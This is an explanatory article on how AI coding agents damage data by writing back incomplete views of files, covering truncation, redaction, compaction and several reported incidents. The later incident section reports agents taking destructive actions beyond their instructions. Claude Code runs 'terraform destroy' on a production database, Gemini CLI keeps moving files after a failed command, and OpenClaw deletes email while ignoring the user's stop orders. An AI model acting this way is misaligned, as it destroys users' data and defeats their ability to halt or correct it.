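# AI agents that write back an incomplete view of a system

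## What is a lossy view, and how does writing it back do damage?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools to complete a task on a computer system. It can read and edit files, run commands, and query and change databases. The model often sees an incomplete copy of what it is working on. For example, a long file may be cut short, or a password may be replaced with asterisks. An agent that only reads this copy may waste effort or reach a wrong answer. Saving an edited version of the copy over the original is worse, because it deletes whatever the copy left out and overwrites the real password with asterisks.

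### The agent and the text that reaches it

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls and determines what text the model receives. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, notes that some engineers use "scaffold" for part of this layer and others use "harness" for everything that is not the model. This section uses "harness" in that broad sense.

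*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the parts of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, work together. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as run ls (the command that lists the files in a folder) and report the output. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces an answer for the user.

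The prompt grows with every round, but each model has a context window, which is the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, including both input and output. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with something shorter and continues from there. Engineers call this step compaction.

The system state is the real contents of the file, record or configuration that the agent is working on. The view is the representation of that state that reaches the agent, such as the text of a file in its prompt, which is distinct from the file on the disk. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, draws a similar distinction between what an agent reports when it finishes and the actual result. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but all that counts is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

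An agent's view can be incomplete even when its context window has plenty of room. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) reports this in an agent that diagnoses faults from records of Linux activity. Across 720 runs, the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the window, yet the harness shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before the model received them, because it applied its own length limit to each result regardless of how much room remained.

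### Five kinds of lossy view

A view is lossy if nobody could recover the full system state from it. One test is whether two different states could produce the same view. For example, if a tool prints only the first 50 entries of any list, a list of 50 entries and a list of 200 can look identical, and the agent can't tell from the output which one the system holds. A view that differs from the state only in format, such as showing 0.2 kg as 200 g or indenting a file more neatly, isn't lossy because it keeps the information.

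| Kind of view | What reaches the agent | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truncated | Part of the content, up to a length limit | Everything past the cut |
| Summarized | A shorter account of the content | Exact wording, and any detail the summary omits |
| Redacted | The content with placeholders such as *** in it | The sensitive values behind the placeholders |
| Format-converted | The content in another format | Whatever the other format has no place for |
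| Stale | A full copy from an earlier moment | Changes that someone else has made since |

Format conversion is probably the least familiar of these. On Google Cloud, a document called an allow policy lists who holds which permissions and can attach conditions to them, such as an expiry date. According to Google Cloud's *Understanding allow policies*, a program that requests the policy without naming a format version receives version 1, which has no field for conditions. The policy it gets is well-formed but lacks the conditions. Google advises against editing conditional permissions from a version 1 copy, because the editor cannot tell when those permissions apply.

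A stale view differs from the other four in that it was once complete. The same Google documentation gives the standard case: System A reads a policy, System B saves a new version of it, and System A then saves its own edit of the old copy, which can wipe out B's change. A truncated, redacted, summarized or converted view was never complete, not even at the moment the tool produced it. (Compaction can blur this a little. The agent may have read the whole file an hour earlier, but the summary it now works from never contained the whole file.)

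Stale and truncated copies need different remedies. A version check accepts a write only if the state has not changed since the writer read it. This catches a stale copy, but not a truncated copy of a file that nobody else has touched. Rereading has the same limit. In tests of command-line agents, *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found only one tool that checked for concurrent updates, yet the agents preserved the other writer's edit in 99 of 99 valid runs, either by reading the file again or by appending to it. Both methods protect against staleness, but if a tool cuts a file off at line 50, a second reading will stop at line 50 too.

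### Marked and silent loss

Loss is marked when the view shows that something is missing, and silent otherwise. For example, a truncated list might end with the line "150 more entries not shown", or it might just stop. In the Google example the loss is marked, because the platform adds the string "_withcond_" and a code to the name of the affected role. A reader who knows this convention can tell that a condition exists, but not what it is.

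*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) studied agents that query biological databases. It defines a silent failure as a tool call that appears to succeed but returns insufficient information for the task, with nothing adequately disclosing this to the agent or user downstream. In the paper's example, a database interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent reports them as "the records". The paper also observed, without quantifying it, that its agent generally told the user about loud failures such as a refused login but often didn't mention possible truncation. This is not very surprising, because silent truncation, unlike a refused login, produces no error message.

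Some marks help much more than others. Some harnesses add advice on how to fetch the missing part, as did most of the truncation markers that *TurnCost* (2026) counted in coding agents' logs. A row of asterisks helps less, because the reader has to recognise it as a mask and not a strange password. A stale view normally carries no mark, because the copy was up to date when the tool produced it.

### How writing back turns a gap into a loss

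Most edits involve reading a copy of some state, changing the copy, and saving it over the original, which programmers call read-modify-write. The damage depends on how the save works.

In a full replacement, the submitted version replaces everything stored. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, has a request of this type called PUT. The HTTP standard, *RFC 9110*, defines it as creating or replacing the state of a resource with the state in the request. In a partial update, the writer specifies only the changes, and the system leaves the rest alone. *PATCH Method for HTTP* (Dusseault and Snell, 2010) added a request for partial updates because PUT allowed only complete replacement. A text editor's search-and-replace command is also a partial update.

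In a full replacement, a writer deletes an entry by leaving it out. The receiving system gets a shorter list and can't distinguish an entry the writer removed on purpose from one the writer never saw.

This hazard is older than AI agents. HTTP lets a client request only part of a resource, and nothing then prevents the client from submitting that part as the whole by mistake. The previous edition of the standard required servers to reject any PUT request with a header marking its content as a fragment. Such a request was probably "partial content that has been mistakenly PUT as a full representation", according to a passage in a message by Thomson (2021) to the HTTP working group's mailing list. The rule could help only when the client labelled the fragment as a fragment, which an agent has no reason to do if its view was silently truncated.

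### A worked example

In an invented example, a web service's settings file holds 202 values: a port number (the numbered channel on which the service listens), a database password, and 200 network addresses that may connect. A user asks an agent to change only the port, from 8080 to 9090. The agent's file-reading tool masks the password and prints only the first 50 addresses, so the view contains 51 true values and one placeholder.

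| | Stored before | Agent's view | Stored after full replacement | Stored after partial update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Port | 8080 | 8080 | 9090 | 9090 |
| Password | the real password | `********` | `********` | the real password |
| Allowed addresses | 200 | first 50 | first 50 | 200 |
| Values lost | | | 151 | 0 |

The user wanted to change one value and keep the other 201, but only 50 of those 201 survive the full replacement. The service now sends its database eight asterisks as a password and rejects 150 clients that it used to admit. If the list had held blocked addresses instead of allowed ones, the same write would have let in 150 unwanted visitors, and people might have taken longer to complain.

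The agent made no mistake in the edit itself. It changed the right number, copied everything else in the view exactly, and can truthfully report that the port is now 9090. Rereading the file with the same tool may not reveal the damage, because the agent would see the new port, a masked password and 50 addresses, just as it would after a correct edit. If the original view had ended with a note about 150 further addresses, the only clue would be that the note is now missing.

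Interfaces that work this way are common. Amazon's cloud firewall stores sets of network addresses, and AWS warns that its *UpdateIPSet* operation "completely replaces" the stored settings with the ones in the request. AWS tells callers to retrieve the set, change it, and send back the complete specification. This procedure works for a caller who has the complete set, but it is also the procedure that caused the damage described above.

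A partial update protects only the settings it leaves out. Suppose the user had asked the agent to add one address, and the tool could update individual settings but treated the whole list as a single setting. The agent would then submit the 50 addresses it had plus the new one. The password would be unchanged, but the other 150 addresses would still be lost.

An agent that only reads a truncated view leaves the evidence intact for someone else to read, even if its own diagnosis is wrong. In a controlled test, Sehgal and colleagues put the truncation fault back into a repaired version of their harness. For one class of faults, the diagnosing agent still named the right culprit in 15 of 15 runs, against 14 of 15 without the truncation. But the median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68, because the agent had to find the answer by another route. It did worse when there were few other routes,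 with 0 of 5 correct diagnoses on a large production record against 3 of 6 for the repaired harness. After a full replacement from a lossy view, by contrast, the missing addresses exist only in a backup, if there is one.

### Three other faults that look the same from outside

A user who asked for a new port number and finds 150 addresses missing might suspect that the model miscopied text it had in full. This does happen. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) gave models entire documents in the context window and asked for ten edits, each followed by an instruction to undo it, so that a perfect editor would end up with the original. Over the 20 steps, the best models of last spring corrupted about 25% of the content on average. Around 80% of the degradation across models came from occasional large errors, and in the stronger models most of it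 was altered rather than deleted text. Better models should miscopy less, but they will not lose fewer addresses in the settings-file case, because even a perfect copy would include the asterisks.

In the settings-file case, the user wanted the agent to write to the file and the agent had permission to do so, so a permission check would not have flagged the write. The agent would have exceeded its authority if it had had all the addresses in its view, decided that 150 of them looked unused, and deliberately deleted them unasked.

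An attacker may also have altered the view. *Ring-0 by Default* reports a small demonstration in which the agent accepted a forged time in all 15 runs when a tool returned it. It also reports that a forged date in a file changed nothing in 30 runs, because the agents ran the system's own date command. Unlike a forged view, a truncated or redacted view contains only true values apart from its placeholders, so proof that the text came from the genuine system would not reveal the problem.

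An engineer with good logs can usually separate these cases by comparing the original file, the view and the agent's submitted text. If the submitted text matches the view apart from the requested change, and the view was missing some of the file's content, the cause is a lossy view. If the submitted text differs from the view in ways nobody requested, the cause is miscopying or overreach, and the agent's recorded reasoning may show which. If the view contains values that the system never held, that suggests tampering or a broken tool.

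## Where do the gaps in an agent's view come from?

In the settings-file example, a single tool masked the password and cut the address list short. In practice, a tool result usually passes through several programs before the model receives it. A service or disk supplies the data, a tool captures it and may convert it, and the harness hides secrets and applies a length limit. The result then stays in the conversation until the harness deletes or summarizes it to make room. Content can be lost at each step, and a program late in the chain generally can't detect what an earlier one dropped.

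### What the source sends

Some content is missing from an agent's view because the source never sent it. Most APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data from a service, return long lists one page at a time, so a caller that doesn't ask for the second page gets only the first. A person browsing a website sees a "next" button, but an agent has to notice a field in the response that points to the next page, which it can't do if the tool between it and the API discards that field.

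Search tools also cap their results, and they filter them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two search tools that are on by default only in its Windows version. According to Anthropic, the tool that finds files by name returns at most 100 files and flags when it hits the cap. The tool that searches inside files skips everything on the project's ignore list, which tells version-control software what not to track. Developers often put local settings files on that list, so an agent looking for every use of a setting can miss the most important file.

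The source may also give the agent an old copy of the data. A cache stores data so that a program can reuse it without fetching the original again. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* for Codex lists cached and live modes for web search. In cached mode, an agent may be reading last week's version of a page.

Unsaved changes in a text editor also cause gaps in an agent's view. The editor holds the user's typing in memory until the user saves, so a tool that reads the disk returns the last saved version. If the user has just typed three new addresses into the settings file, the agent's copy lacks them. A version check doesn't detect the gap, because the file on the disk hasn't changed since the agent read it.

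### Conversion to plain text or Markdown

Tools often convert web pages and word-processor documents to Markdown, a plain-text notation with symbols for headings, lists, links and simple tables. Standard Markdown has no notation for reviewers' comments, tracked changes, merged table cells or page layout, so a converter has to drop or approximate them. This is harmless if the agent only answers a question about a contract. If the agent edits the Markdown and replaces the original with the converted result, the contract loses its comments.

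Converters also drop content that the new format could have held. Anthropic's *Tools reference*, which documents Claude Code's tools, contains a table of output limits. Its Markdown version keeps the table, but a plain-text copy of the web version omits it. The only sign of the omission is the sentence introducing the table, which ends in a colon and is followed directly by the next paragraph.

When Claude Code reads a web page, its main model usually doesn't receive the page's text. Instead, it sends a question to a separate model, which reads the page and returns an answer. Anthropic warns that Claude's reply can omit anything on the page that the question didn't cover. Claude Code also shrinks large images to fit the model's limits, which can blur fine detail in a screenshot.

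A file's character encoding, the rules for storing its letters as bytes, can be lost when an agent writes the file back. Claude Code's editing tools reject changes to many files in older encodings. An agent can get around this by deleting the file and creating it again, but the new file uses the modern UTF-8 encoding instead of the original one.

### A silent loss while capturing output

Agents do much of their work through a shell, the program that runs typed commands. The harness has to capture what each command prints and detect where the output ends. *The Silent Data Loss Bug in Agent Shell Tooling* (Bob, 2026) describes how gptme, a command-line agent, did this incorrectly for months.

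After each command, gptme's shell tool printed an end marker. It then read the output line by line, stopped at the line containing the marker, and discarded that line. This works when the output ends with a newline, the character that starts a new line, because the marker then has a line to itself. But some commands and files don't end with one. If a command printed "yes" without a newline, the marker landed on the same line, and the tool discarded both. The agent received an empty result and an exit code of 0, which signals success.

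Bob gives the example of a settings file containing only the word "production". The agent would conclude that the file was empty and use default settings. In a longer file, the same bug would hide only the last line, which is arguably worse because the rest would look normal. If the 200 addresses from the settings-file example were in a separate file with no final newline, the agent would receive 199 of them, and replacing the whole file with those 199 would delete the last address.

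No length limit was involved, so a larger context window wouldn't have helped. The fix was 11 lines of code that keep any text that comes before the marker. An existing test covered this case, but its check was too loose to catch the missing output.

Other capture faults have produced equally plausible results. Older versions of Claude Code answered a malformed search pattern with "No files found", even when the text existed. Newer versions return an error. *Silent Tool Truncation* describes another Claude Code fault, in which responses of 8,000 characters shrank to about 700, partly because a buffer between two programs overflowed. The complete response was on the user's disk but never reached the model. Pan also warns that some programs shorten only the transcript on the developer's screen, so a developer may see less than the model did.

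### Redaction by field name and by value

Redaction removes content on purpose, but both of the common methods also hide things that aren't secret.

A redactor that works by field name masks the value of any field whose name contains a word such as "password", "secret", "key" or "token". Codex's own settings show the difficulty, because "token" can mean either a credential or one of the word fragments in which models process text. OpenAI's reference lists these fields, among others:

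| Codex setting | What it holds | Secret? | Masked by a filter on "token"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `experimental_bearer_token` | A credential | Yes | Yes |
| `bearer_token_env_var` | The name of the variable where a credential is stored | No | Yes |
| `model_auto_compact_token_limit` | A number | No | Yes |
| `http_headers` | Extra text to send with each request, which may include a credential | Sometimes | No |

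The filter hides two harmless values and can miss a real credential. If an agent wrote this file back in full, a row of asterisks would replace the number that controls compaction.

A redactor that works by value takes a list of the actual secrets and replaces them wherever they appear. This catches a password in the middle of an error message, where there is no field name to identify it. But it also hides harmless text when a secret is an ordinary word. Suppose a test database's password is "postgres", which is also the name of a popular database program and its usual administrator account. A settings file that lists the program, account, password and database name could then show `***` four times, although only the password is secret. Short numeric passwords cause the same problem, because the same digits can appear in dates, port numbers and prices. The method also misses secrets stored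 in an encoded form, since the characters no longer match.

Some systems withhold secrets from the agent entirely. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work. This protects them better than masking does, but it leaves no placeholder, so an agent that lists the available settings sees no sign that others existed.

### Length limits

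A harness that shortens a long result can keep the start, the end, or both. Keeping the start suits files and lists. Keeping the end often suits the log of a failed build, because the error tends to come last. Sample code from Vercel, a web-hosting company, keeps only the last 5,000 characters of a command's output. If the harness keeps both ends and doesn't mark where it removed the middle, an agent could read them as continuous text.

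Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, shared a complaint from the developer Mario Zechner that Codex cut the middle out of any output above 256 lines or 10 kilobytes, leaving only the first and last 128 lines. Codex already marked the cut by then. The log of code changes in *codex-rs* (2025) shows that an OpenAI developer had added a truncation message that August to avoid confusing the model with incomplete output. A later change, *Move shell to use truncate_text (#6842)*, switched to counting tokens, so the message now gives the number of tokens removed instead of the number of lines omitted out of the total.

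Users can now adjust the limit. A sample settings file from OpenAI allows 12,000 tokens for each tool output.

Claude Code's default limits vary by tool:

| What the agent does | Limit | What the model receives beyond the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs a command that succeeds | About 30,000 characters | A short preview from the start and the location of a saved file |
| Runs a command that fails | About 10,000 characters | An excerpt from the start and end, with no saved file |
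| Reads a whole text file | 25,000 tokens | The first part, with a notice that the view is partial |
| Reads a whole text file above 256 KB | None of it fits | An error that recommends reading a portion or searching |

In Claude Code, an output of 20,000 characters arrives whole if the command succeeded but loses about half its length if the command failed. A command can count as failed even when it worked correctly. For example, cmp, which compares two files, exits with code 1 when they differ, and Claude Code treats that as a failure.

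According to Anthropic, when a command fails, Claude Code reads back a limited window of the output, 30,000 characters by default, and takes the excerpt from that window. If the log is very long, the excerpt may therefore lack the log's actual beginning or end.

### Saved files, previews and the Cursor gap

Saving the full result to a file prevents permanent loss, since the agent can open the file if the preview isn't enough. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, adopted this approach for long results. The company describes truncation as the common practice among coding agents and warns that truncating results can lose data.

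The approach depends on saving a copy whenever the harness cuts something, and in June 2026 Cursor's command-line version didn't always do that. A bug report on the company's forum, *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool*, noted that the harness cut command output at 20,000 characters but saved a full copy only above 40,000. A Cursor employee confirmed the diagnosis and had no date for a fix. If a command printed 50,000 characters, the agent could read all of them in the saved file, but if it printed 30,000, about the last third was not saved.

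The employee worked around this by saving the command's output to a file from the start and then reading that file. An agent that discovers afterwards that the output was cut off has to run the command again. That is fine for listing a folder, but not for a script that charges customers or deletes old records.

A saved copy also has to be readable. In another thread on the forum, *MCP file-read tool endlessly chains temp files for large outputs*, a user describes a tool connected to Cursor through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving models access to outside software. When the tool returned a long file, Cursor moved the result into a temporary file, and reading that file hit a 1,000-line limit. The reply recommended filtering and truncating the data inside the tool before returning it. This avoids the chain of temporary files, but the removed content never reaches Cursor.

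### Clearing old tool results

A result that reaches the model intact can still disappear later. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears old tool results from the conversation. By default, it starts when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. It removes the oldest results first, keeps the three most recent, and replaces each of the others with a note that something was removed. The model's original tool calls stay unless the developer clears those too.

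After clearing, the model can see that it opened the settings file, but not what the file contained. The LangChain toolkit copies this behavior in *Class ClearToolUsesEdit*, which uses "[cleared]" as its sample replacement text. The developer's program still has the full conversation, because Anthropic edits only what goes to the model.

Anthropic reasons that old file contents are "no longer needed once Claude has processed them". That is usually true if the agent read a file to learn something, but not if it read the file at the start, spent an hour on other work, and now plans to write the whole file back. The agent can read the file again, and the placeholder gives it a reason to. Developers can also exempt particular tools from clearing or give the model a place to store notes. If the model can store notes, it receives a warning before clearing begins, but notes are a summary, so the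 agent can't safely replace the whole file from them.

### Compaction, step by step

Compaction replaces the conversation itself. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes an automatic version that runs on the company's servers:

1. The server detects that the prompt has passed a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens.
2. The model writes a summary of the conversation so far.
3. The server stores the summary in a special block, and the model continues from it.
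4. On later requests, the server drops everything that came before the block.

The default instruction is to write down anything helpful, including the current state, next steps and what the model has learned. It doesn't require exact copies of files. Developers can replace it with their own, for example to preserve code and variable names.

Harnesses differ in when they compact. Docker's agent waits until the conversation fills an estimated 90% of the context window. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the same default for a compaction option in its testing software. Anthropic's threshold of 150,000 tokens is 15% of the million-token window that many of its current models offer.

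Anthropic's documentation includes a sample summary from an older version of compaction, which runs in the developer's own program. The sample agent had analyzed 52 files, and compaction reduced about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 3,000. One line records that the agent found three deprecated dependencies (outdated components that the software relies on) but doesn't name them. Anthropic advises against this version for tasks that need precise recall of early details or "exact state across many variables". Editing a long settings file from memory is one such task.

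Some of the conversation can survive compaction word for word. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends a version in which the developer's program decides when to compact and can leave the latest exchanges untouched. Claude Code also tries to restore files after compacting. It rereads up to five of the files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified. According to Anthropic, a file above 5,000 tokens comes back only as a reference to its location, so the text of the longest files, which are the hardest to reconstruct from a summary, doesn't return.

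OpenAI's compaction produces an encrypted item that carries key information forward but isn't meant for people to read. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user's message remains in plain text beside it. An engineer investigating a bad write can still check the original conversation if the developer kept it, but can't read the compacted item to see which details the model still had.

Clearing a result leaves a placeholder where the content used to be. Compaction instead produces a summary that reads as continuous prose, so even an agent that knows it is working from a summary can't see where something was left out.

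### Why designers accept these losses

Some gaps come from leaving text out of the conversation to save money. The model processes the whole conversation on every call, so a 25,000-token file that stays in it for 100 calls adds 2.5 million input tokens. Providers discount repeated text but still charge for it.

Long prompts can also make agents worse at their work. In *20k command result limit is far too little*, a Cursor employee said that long terminal output confuses agents and uses many more tokens. Anthropic also cites declining response quality, along with the context window limit, as a reason to compact long prompts.

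This argument has limits, because an agent also does worse when the harness removes the part that contains the answer. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Vaughan, 2026) discusses research that found accuracy depends mainly on whether the first chunk of a tool's response includes the relevant content. Vaughan recommends raising Codex's output limit as far as the context window allows. Recent versions of Claude Code similarly let the model request a whole text file in one call, up to the space left in the context window.

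Larger context windows and cheaper tokens should make truncation less common, but they don't remove the need to keep secrets from the agent. A password in the prompt goes to the model provider, may remain in logs, and could reach an attacker who tricks the agent into repeating it. There would be good reason to hide the settings file's password from the agent even if the harness had no length limits.

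## What has gone wrong in practice?

Redaction caused the clearest public case of an agent writing back an incomplete view. In early 2026, Cursor's cloud agents replaced ordinary settings with "[REDACTED]" in lines of code unrelated to their tasks. In some other reports, a tool held the partial copy and the model did nothing wrong. In several of the best-known deletions, the agent issued a delete command, and nobody saved an incomplete copy.

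### Cursor's cloud agents and [REDACTED]

A user reported the problem in a post on Cursor's forum, *Cursor Cloud is redacting environment variable values found in code*. The user had stored environment variables (named settings that programs read from the system) in Cursor. When an agent edited a file that contained one of those variables' values, the value turned into [REDACTED], even on lines the agent had no reason to touch. The user guessed that Cursor was scanning the whole of every edited file for secrets, and asked for it to scan only the changed lines.

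A Cursor employee gave a different explanation. When a user classifies a secret as "Redacted", Cursor strips its value from everything the model receives, including file contents and tool outputs. The model receives [REDACTED] in place of the value and may write that text back to the file. The employee asked whether the user had classified variables such as `AWS_DEFAULT_REGION` this way. That variable holds a program's default Amazon region, which isn't secret and can appear in many places in a company's code. The user confirmed that the variable was classified as Redacted and hadn't needed to be.

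The workaround was to reserve the Redacted setting for real passwords, keys and tokens. Cursor still encrypts the other values, but it no longer hides them from the model. This reduces the number of placeholders, but an agent could still overwrite a real password that appears in the code. The employee agreed that this shouldn't happen even with real secrets. The problem "should be fixed now", according to a later reply that didn't explain what had changed.

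The evidence for this explanation is good, though the employee called it only the "most likely" one. The explanation accounts for which values changed, and the user confirmed the setting it depends on. Nobody in the thread mentions any permanent loss. Coding agents usually present their work as a list of changed lines, so a reviewer can spot a stray placeholder before accepting the changes. An agent that updates a customer database may not produce such a list.

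### A 12-byte edit that removed a third of a file

*Agent StrReplace truncates files > 8 MiB (silent data loss)* (Raghav, July 2026) reports a worse loss in Cursor's desktop editor. The damaged file described a scene in Unity, software for making video games, and was about 12 MB, with 452,917 lines. Raghav had asked the agent to change the name "Main Camera" to "Main Camera_CURSOR_TEST", which adds 12 bytes.

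The edited file was 8,388,620 bytes long, which is exactly 8 MiB (8,388,608 bytes) plus the 12 bytes the edit added. About 149,000 lines were missing and the file stopped in the middle of a word, but the tool reported success.

A Cursor employee confirmed the cause in a few minutes. The editing tool read at most 8 MiB of the file, made the change in that copy, and saved the copy over the original without checking whether it was complete. The model had called the tool to change one line, but the tool replaced the whole file with a truncated copy. Neither the model nor the user could have inferred this from the tool's name or inputs.

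This is the best-documented case. Raghav made the same edit with sed, a standard command-line editing program, and only one line changed. The employee later repeated the test on a newer version of Cursor with a 14 MiB file, and the file lost 173,000 lines. Cursor fixed the fault in version 3.24. The tools now return an error instead of editing files above 8 MiB, and the agent switches to a command such as sed.

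Raghav seems to have suspected the problem before running the test, because Cursor's review panel had earlier shown hundreds of thousands of changed lines and the program had become unstable. If the file had been only 100 bytes over the limit, the tool would have cut off just the last few lines, and the loss might have gone unnoticed.

### Files that ended up empty

Another Cursor user lost the contents of files that the agent had only read. According to *Agent Read tool silently zeroes out files in external repositories*, the agent was working on one project in May 2026 and opened files in two neighboring projects for reference. Six of those files ended up empty, the largest of which had held 22,604 bytes of code for calculating charges. The user noticed only when the application failed to compile or run, and then recovered the files from Git, which stores earlier versions.

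The agent hadn't called an editing tool on any of the six files that became empty, and its settings were supposed to limit writing to the main project. A Cursor employee called this a "confirmed bug class" in which Cursor's cached copy of a file can differ from the file on disk. Cursor probably saved an empty cached copy over each real file, but the employee didn't describe how it happened or announce a fix.

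A command can also create the incomplete view that it writes back. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, _Z11 describes a command that Google's coding tool Antigravity ran while reorganizing code for a hardware device. The command opened each file for writing before reading its contents, changing them and saving the result. Python empties a file as soon as it is opened this way, so the command read an empty file each time and saved almost nothing back.

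The command damaged about 54 files and deleted roughly 6,000 lines from a project that had compiled before it ran. Antigravity's undo function had no visible effect, and restoring the files from Git lost the user's uncommitted work. A Google employee couldn't reproduce the problem and asked for the prompt and logs. The explanation comes from one anonymous account, but it is plausible because the command that the user quotes would empty any file it processed.

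### Wiki pages that lose their formatting

Confluence is wiki software from Atlassian. Its pages can contain colored panels, status labels, nested task lists and macros, which are elements such as an automatic table of contents. Atlassian's Rovo MCP connector lets outside agents such as Claude read and edit these pages.

In *Confluence MCP & page macros*, Duemlein (July 2025) reported that Confluence pages lost their layouts, page properties and tables of contents when the MCP connector fetched and updated them. Duemlein noted that another company's connector had an option to skip the conversion to Markdown, which suggests that the conversion caused the loss.

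The connector makes this worse because, according to Atlassian's *Support partial/targeted page updates (node-level edits) to avoid full-page rewrites*, the model must supply the entire body of a page for every update. The main complaint in the request is that adding one line to a long page uses up much of the context window, but the same design also turns every small edit into a full replacement.

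Atlassian's public issue tracker confirms that an agent's edit can delete unrelated content. *Confluence MCP partial page update silently strips nested task list nodes* describes a reproducible case. When a page has a task list at least two levels deep and a user asks an agent to change something else, such as a heading or a number in a table, the nested tasks disappear. The entry's priority is "minor". A separate, unresolved request lists panels, merged table cells, mentions and images among the content that Atlassian's own Rovo agents reduce to plain Markdown, "resulting in data loss".

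According to another Atlassian tracker entry, when a program submits Markdown, the server often flattens nested lists and panels while converting it to Confluence's own format. An agent could therefore lose this structure when writing a page back, even if it had seen all of it and tried to preserve it.

*Critical Defect* (Wilson, 2026) describes a related failure that can occur without a lossy view. Wilson used Claude through the connector to rename and reorganize pages in a live workspace. To leave the text unchanged, Claude sent updates with a new title and no body. The system handled each update as a full replacement and treated the missing body as an instruction to clear the page.

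There is strong evidence that these losses occur, since user reports and issues in Atlassian's own tracker describe similar ones, but none of it shows how many pages were damaged. Readers would quickly notice an empty page, but they could miss the loss of a panel or a few nested tasks because the page still looks normal.

### DataTalks.Club and the missing state file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. On February 26, 2026, he lost its course platform while using Claude Code to set up a different website. His unusually detailed account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (Grigorev, 2026), includes an incomplete view of the system, but something else destroyed the database.

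Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to written configurations. Terraform keeps a state file listing what it has created. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left this file on the old one. When Claude Code ran Terraform on the new computer, the state file was missing, so Terraform started building everything again as if nothing existed yet. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and canceled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

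The destruction came during the cleanup:

1. Grigorev asked Claude Code to find and delete only the duplicates, and it began doing so with Amazon's command-line tool.
2. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources.
3. Claude Code unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the current one. Grigorev didn't notice.
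4. Claude Code decided that it would be cleaner to remove the duplicates with `terraform destroy`, which deletes the resources listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run.

The old file listed the real course platform. The command deleted its network, load balancers, database and automated backups, and with them two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev found out when he checked the platform and it was down. Amazon's support staff found a backup that he couldn't see in his own account, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

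In this case, an old state file replaced a current one, and the harm came from the old file's contents rather than from anything missing in it. Claude Code apparently mistook the file's list of production systems for a list of duplicates. Grigorev blames himself for delegating the commands and for not testing his backups. He had also overruled Claude's advice to keep the two projects separate, because combining them would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Grigorev, lists a mode that skips permission prompts among the contributing causes. Nolan (2026) covered the case for Fortune in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, but Grigorev's post is better evidence because it gives the sequence of events.

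### Gemini CLI and the folder that may not have existed

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, Gemini's command to create the folder failed, but Gemini continued as if the folder existed, and the moves that followed overwrote all but one of the files.

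The proposed mechanism relies on a move command's ability to rename files. If a folder called "project" exists, moving a file to "project" puts the file inside it. If no such folder exists, the same command renames the file "project". Each later file moved to "project" would then overwrite the one before it, leaving only the last.

This explanation may be wrong. Gupta wrote that he had almost no knowledge of the Windows command line and had produced the analysis with AI help. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, one commenter wrote that the Windows command refuses to move several files to a single name and stops with an error. Another noted that overwriting should have left one file with the intended folder's name, but the session's output showed no such file.

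According to Gemini's apology, quoted in ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*, the folder command "likely failed silently" and the moves sent the files to "an unknown location". This explanation is a guess by the same model that had misjudged the situation. Gupta posted what he described as the full session, which is decent evidence that Gemini lost track of the files, but nobody has shown where they went.

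A later Cursor report, *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, shows that agents can destroy files in the way Gupta described. An agent wrote a renaming script for the bash shell but ran it in zsh. The part that should have given each file a different name didn't work there, so every file received the same name and only the last one survived. In both cases, the agent acted on a false belief about the system rather than saving an incomplete copy of a file's contents. It could have checked that belief first, for example by listing the destination folder or printing the new names.

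### OpenClaw and the lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to her email. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and wait for her approval before acting. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction in the process.

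Yue's screenshots show the agent running commands to clear out old messages. One command had a comment to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except messages on a list to keep. Yue told the agent to stop several times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Her account doesn't include the number of messages she lost for good.

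The screenshots are good evidence that the agent deleted mail against Yue's orders, but the evidence that compaction was the cause is weaker. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue adds that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files. She thought she might have missed one but hadn't figured that part out. Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent ignored orders she sent while it was deleting, unless those messages didn't reach the model in time. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) doesn't add independent evidence, because it relies on a news report of Yue's account.

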